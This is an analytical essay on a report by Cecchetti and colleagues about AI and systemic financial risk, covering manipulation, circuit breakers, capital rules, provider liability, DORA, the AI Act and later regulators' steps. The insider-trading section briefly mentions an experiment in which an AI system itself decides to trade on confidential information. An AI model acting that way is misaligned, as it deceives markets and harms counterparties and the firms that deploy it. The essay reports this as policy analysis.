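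The report describes manipulation as the main route to a crisis. Someone uses AI to persuade many investors to take the same position, then bets against it. When the investors find out, they all try to get out at once, and those who hold illiquid assets with short-term funding lose the most. A footnote gives a simpler example, a viral deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) that starts a bank run. The attacker wouldn't need to break into anything. If enough depositors believed a fake video of a bank's chief executive admitting it was insolvent, and could withdraw their money by phone, the bank might run out of cash before it could convince them the video was fake.

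The report compares the manipulation of investors to what Citigroup did on MTS, an electronic bond network, "in August 2024". That date can't be right, because the regulator's notice that the report cites is from June 2005. The intended date is presumably August 2004. The correction matters because it means a bank could disrupt a market in this way two decades ago, without today's AI. AI could make such schemes cheaper and available to more people.

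The report's explanation of malicious use links it to common exposure, interconnectedness and liquidity mismatch, but not to lack of substitutability. This gap is surprising, because the report gives payment systems and central counterparties as examples both of services without substitutes and of targets. An attack on one of many similar banks might be containable. But if an attack stopped a central counterparty, trading firms could be unable to complete their trades or know what they owed, even if all the firms were sound.

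On 20 November 2026, after the report came out, Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats the biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). She described the attackers as anonymous and hard to trace, and said that "toxic states" might be financing some of them.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of that month, which EconoTimes summarises, explains why attackers may have an advantage. More capable and autonomous AI makes attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and cheap autonomous tools make them easier to launch. Banks have to protect all their systems, pay for frontier models and follow their own governance rules, and regulation slows their decisions. Attackers don't follow these rules and need to find only one weakness.

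The review also notes that publicly disclosed cyberattacks have increased considerably in recent years. This is weak evidence about AI, because geopolitical tensions also contributed to the increase and the count depends on what victims disclose. The concentration of technology providers is a stronger reason for concern, since a break-in at one provider could affect many banks.

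## What does the report want authorities to do, and would it work?

Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to adjust existing rules and spend much more on supervision. They think this is justified because AI worsens three market failures, which are situations where a free market allocates goods or services inefficiently. *Imperfect competition* means a few sellers are powerful enough to impose terms on their customers. *Information asymmetry* means one side of a deal knows something important that the other can't easily find out. *Bounded rationality* means people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they settle for decisions that are good enough.

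According to the report, some systemic risks, such as those from leverage and interconnectedness, don't always come from a market failure and are harder to address through regulation. It also says the EU's macroprudential authorities can't regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Most of the proposals therefore apply to the providers' customers.

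### Capital, liquidity and emergency lending

Capital, the owners' stake in a bank, absorbs losses before depositors do. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that capital requirements for operational risk (losses from failed systems, fraud and similar causes) should reflect more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from individual banks whose use or oversight of AI they consider imprudent.

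Higher capital requirements would help a bank survive its own mistakes, but they would do little to stop many banks from making the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty credit model costs a bank 4% of its assets if no other bank uses it. If every bank uses it, they all try to sell the same bad loans and each bank's loss grows to 9%. Capital worth 8% of assets covers the first loss but not the second. Regulators could raise the requirement to 9%, but to know that they needed to, they would have to know how many banks share the model, which is hard to monitor. A higher requirement for everyone also gives no bank a reason to choose a different model.

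The bank-specific add-on has a similar gap, because supervisors would judge each bank's conduct separately. A bank with excellent controls would face no add-on for using the same model as all its competitors. An add-on that rose with the model's popularity would address uniformity more directly, but Cecchetti and colleagues don't propose one.

Existing tools work better against forced selling. The fund in the earlier example, with leverage of 10, had to sell €45 of shares after a 5% fall. With the same €10 of capital and leverage of 2, it would hold €20 of shares, and after the same fall it would have to sell only €1 of the remaining €19. Even if every fund followed the same faulty model, there would be far fewer forced sales. A leverage limit can therefore reduce the damage from uniformity without reducing uniformity. But the EU's macroprudential framework for investment funds and other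 non-banks was still under development when the report came out.

Liquidity rules require banks to hold enough liquid assets to meet withdrawals during a month of stress. Regulators were already considering changes to these rules because customers can now move deposits online, and AI could make runs even faster. If a bank has €100 of deposits and the rule assumes customers withdraw 10%, the bank needs €10 of liquid assets. If AI agents acting for customers move 25% out in an afternoon, the bank is €15 short. Regulators could assume 25% instead, but the bank would then have less to lend, and there is little evidence yet on the right number.

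When a bank runs out of liquid assets, it needs the central bank. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks may have to lend faster and to more kinds of institution, perhaps with AI managing the process faster than people can. They cite a Bank of England facility for non-banks that opened in January 2025. Such lending would help stop runs. But by their own account, emergency lending encourages firms to take too much risk, and they don't discuss here how offering it to more firms would encourage more of them to do so.

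### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves beyond a set limit. Cecchetti and colleagues think authorities may need to use circuit breakers more widely and more often, probably with the help of AI. A pause gives slower investors time to step in and staff time to check whether a model has gone wrong.

An approaching trading halt can itself cause selling. Cecchetti and colleagues cite Chen and co-authors (2024), who found that prices become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Suppose trading in a share stops after a 10% fall, and the share has already fallen 8%. An investor who needs cash today may not be able to sell after the halt, so she sells now, even if she thinks the price is already too low. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives the next investor more reason to hurry. Trading programs that learned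 where the threshold was could sell ahead of the halt faster than people.

Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say authorities should account for it when setting the triggers. They also want rules that don't drive trading to other countries, but they don't explain how to meet these conditions. Even a well-designed halt helps only if something changes while it lasts, such as new buyers arriving or a firm switching off a faulty model. If every fund's model still recommends selling when trading resumes, prices keep falling.

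Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised a broader version of the idea in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She was raising a question for further study, not proposing a rule. The Bank is also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on experimental simulations of AI traders to find out which aspects of their design lead to herding. If the simulations work, regulators could act on uniformity before a crash, which a circuit breaker can't do.

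### Insider-trading law and labels

Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to review existing insider-trading rules, which assume that a person with confidential information decides to trade on it. An AI system might make that decision instead, as in the experiment described earlier, and it may be unclear whether the user, the firm or the AI provider is responsible. The legal gap is narrower than they suggest, because EU market-abuse law already applies to companies as well as individuals. Clearer rules would give firms a stronger reason to control their trading programs. But insider trading mostly harms the people on the other side of the trade, so this proposal has less to do with systemic risk than the others.

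The report also suggests labelling financial products to show when and how they use AI, for example in a fund's investment strategy or an insurer's pricing. The labels would address the information asymmetry between a firm and its customers. But AI is already common among asset managers, so a label with only the words "uses AI" would soon be on most funds, and investors would learn very little from it.

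A label that named the underlying model would be more useful, because supervisors could see how many firms depended on it. But the label could also make a run easier to start, because investors would know at once which funds to leave if someone discovered a serious flaw in the model. Firms could avoid this by reporting the model's name only to supervisors, though customers would then not learn which model a firm uses.

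### Making providers and users bear more of the risk

The most ambitious proposals would make AI providers keep some "skin in the game" and would require financial firms to be sophisticated enough for the AI they use. Skin in the game means having something to lose. For example, mortgage borrowers have to put up some of their own money, and investors expect hedge fund managers to put most of their wealth into their own funds. Cecchetti and colleagues think a provider with a similar stake would be less likely to encourage reckless uses of its models.

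The report acknowledges that this requires very clear legal responsibility for harm caused by AI, and that the law isn't clear enough yet. The proposal also conflicts with a limit the report accepts at the start, which is that macroprudential authorities can't impose requirements on providers. Supervisors could act indirectly by telling banks to buy only from providers that accept liability, but a bank with very few providers to choose from would struggle to demand this.

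Even a clear liability rule might shift the risk to insurers or AI providers. In a footnote, Cecchetti and colleagues warn that insurers might sell protection against AI losses and build up large, concentrated exposures, much as AIG did before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI provider that had to pay for a very large loss could also fail, and its other customers would then lose a service they might be unable to replace.

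The sophistication requirement is more practical, because it applies to firms that authorities already supervise. A bank would have to show that it understands the risks of the AI it uses, which should reduce excessive trust in AI. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this to the "fit and proper" checks on bank managers. The cost would be hardest on small banks. Some might stop using AI, but others might buy ready-made systems from the same few vendors, which would increase concentration and uniformity.

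### Supervisors with AI of their own

Cecchetti and colleagues write that a supervisor who uses conventional tools to oversee advanced machine-learning systems "will be blind to emerging risks". They describe an arms race between supervisors and the private sector, and want authorities to have more skilled staff, better computers and, ideally, AI systems of their own. Otherwise, supervisors may have to rely on what the industry tells them, as they did with complex derivatives before 2008.

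As a counterexample, the report notes in a footnote that authorities never joined an arms race over high-speed trading, with no apparent consequences for the wider system. It predicts that AI will be different because firms are adopting it much more widely. This seems right, although wide adoption alone doesn't show that supervisors need equally powerful AI. Better data on which firms use which models might do more for less money.

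Jon Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann, two economists whose work Cecchetti and colleagues cite repeatedly, also want authorities to build their own AI capacity, and their plan is more specific. They propose linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms, so that a supervisor could ask how a firm's system would respond to a shock before the shock happened. They also propose central bank lending that starts automatically under set conditions. Cecchetti and colleagues follow them in suggesting that financial stability departments, and not just IT departments, should be responsible for AI.

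The difficulty with both plans is cost. Cecchetti and colleagues say authorities have tight budgets and compete for staff with banks, hedge funds and technology companies. They suggest that authorities pool their resources across the EU, and if possible beyond it, particularly if they have to test AI models before firms can use them. But even a pooled European supervisor probably couldn't afford to develop a frontier model from scratch. Public institutions generally adapt models they buy from commercial providers, and a supervisor that does this could share the blind spots of the banks it supervises.

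### Are existing tools sufficient?

Cecchetti and colleagues write that existing tools, perhaps after recalibration, are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient. In the same section, they say that concentration of providers, model uniformity and more frequent cyberattacks may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework. It's hard to see how the tools can be sufficient if they don't deal with concentration and uniformity, two of the most widely connected features in the report's grid.

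One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish surviving a shock from preventing it. Capital, liquid assets and leverage limits help institutions survive many kinds of shock, including unpredicted ones. They might be enough for resilience even if they did not address what causes shocks. But whether they are enough depends on the size of the shock, and uniformity makes large shocks more likely.

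Cecchetti and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They want authorities to phase in new rules and keep them flexible, because acting too early could hold back useful innovation and acting too late could mean losing control. In a footnote, they add that they are extrapolating from developments up to autumn 2025, and that future AI may change finance so much that authorities need an entirely new approach. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the conclusion hard to test, and they don't say what evidence would show that the existing tools had stopped being sufficient.

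### Can EU law reach the AI providers?

The EU's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European regulators oversee technology companies that the financial sector depends on. Cecchetti and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, where they say that it covers critical IT providers solely for their cloud computing and doesn't address the systemic risks these providers create.

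The claim about cloud computing is wrong. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced on 18 November 2025, sixteen days before the report came out, that the EU's banking, insurance and securities regulators had drawn up a list of critical providers. The 19 companies on it include data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms as well as the large cloud companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and Orange alongside Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*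 also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

The claim about systemic risk is also misleading. Regulators consider a provider's systemic importance and whether customers have alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). These criteria are close to what Cecchetti and colleagues call interconnectedness and lack of substitutability. A fairer claim is that DORA covers services that fail, but not services that work normally and lead all their users to make the same trade.

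Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. Business Quarter reported that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Four years after the EU adopted DORA in December 2022, no specialist AI developer has come under its oversight, which is a bad sign for the hope that policy can evolve as fast as AI.

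Designation would let an overseer demand information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using a provider that ignores recommendations, but this threat is weakest when the provider has no substitute.

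Regulators applying DORA may also overlook some important suppliers, because they choose critical providers partly from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, and that some institutions don't have to keep one. For example, a bank that buys software built on another company's AI model might list only the software company.

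The AI Act reaches the developers more directly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ESRB points out that the Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the provider is established. It therefore matters less to the Commission than to macroprudential authorities that AI providers are foreign.

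But these powers, like the Act's definition of systemic risk, mainly concern what a model can do, not how many banks depend on it. Restricting a model that banks relied on could also cause the kind of disruption regulators want to prevent, much as the American export controls did in June.

### What have authorities done since the report?

The clearest official step is the ESRB's formal warning of June 2026 on AI and cyberattacks, which is "of a general nature". Unlike an ESRB recommendation, a warning doesn't require the authorities that receive it to act on it or explain why they haven't.

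The ESRB is mainly worried that there will be too little time to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Software companies have often had about 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer made it public, and attackers then needed days or weeks to build a working attack. Frontier models can now build one in minutes or hours. If they also find many more flaws, banks may have to choose between leaving their systems exposed and installing fixes without proper testing, which could cause an outage. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders too, but more slowly, and wants EU institutions to have timely access to the new models.

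The ESRB sees no fully effective framework at present for dealing with many simultaneous attacks. This fits the report's passage about fundamental changes better than the phrase "likely sufficient". The EU's three financial regulators supported the warning, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), but they were more positive about existing law. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported that a later joint statement from the regulators called DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation for dealing with highly capable models. This is compatible with the ESRB's position, since existing law can be a solid foundation and still have gaps.

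The ECB told the large banks it supervises to prepare action plans by 31 October 2026. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

No authority appears to have adopted any of the report's proposals because of the report. Some later ideas resemble its proposals. In June, Lagarde called for global AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), and Cecchetti and colleagues had mentioned a similar treaty as an ideal. But people had compared AI with nuclear weapons for years before either did, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence. Breeden's question about market-wide guardrails is also poor evidence, because circuit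 breakers are an obvious starting point for anyone who worries about fast automated trading.
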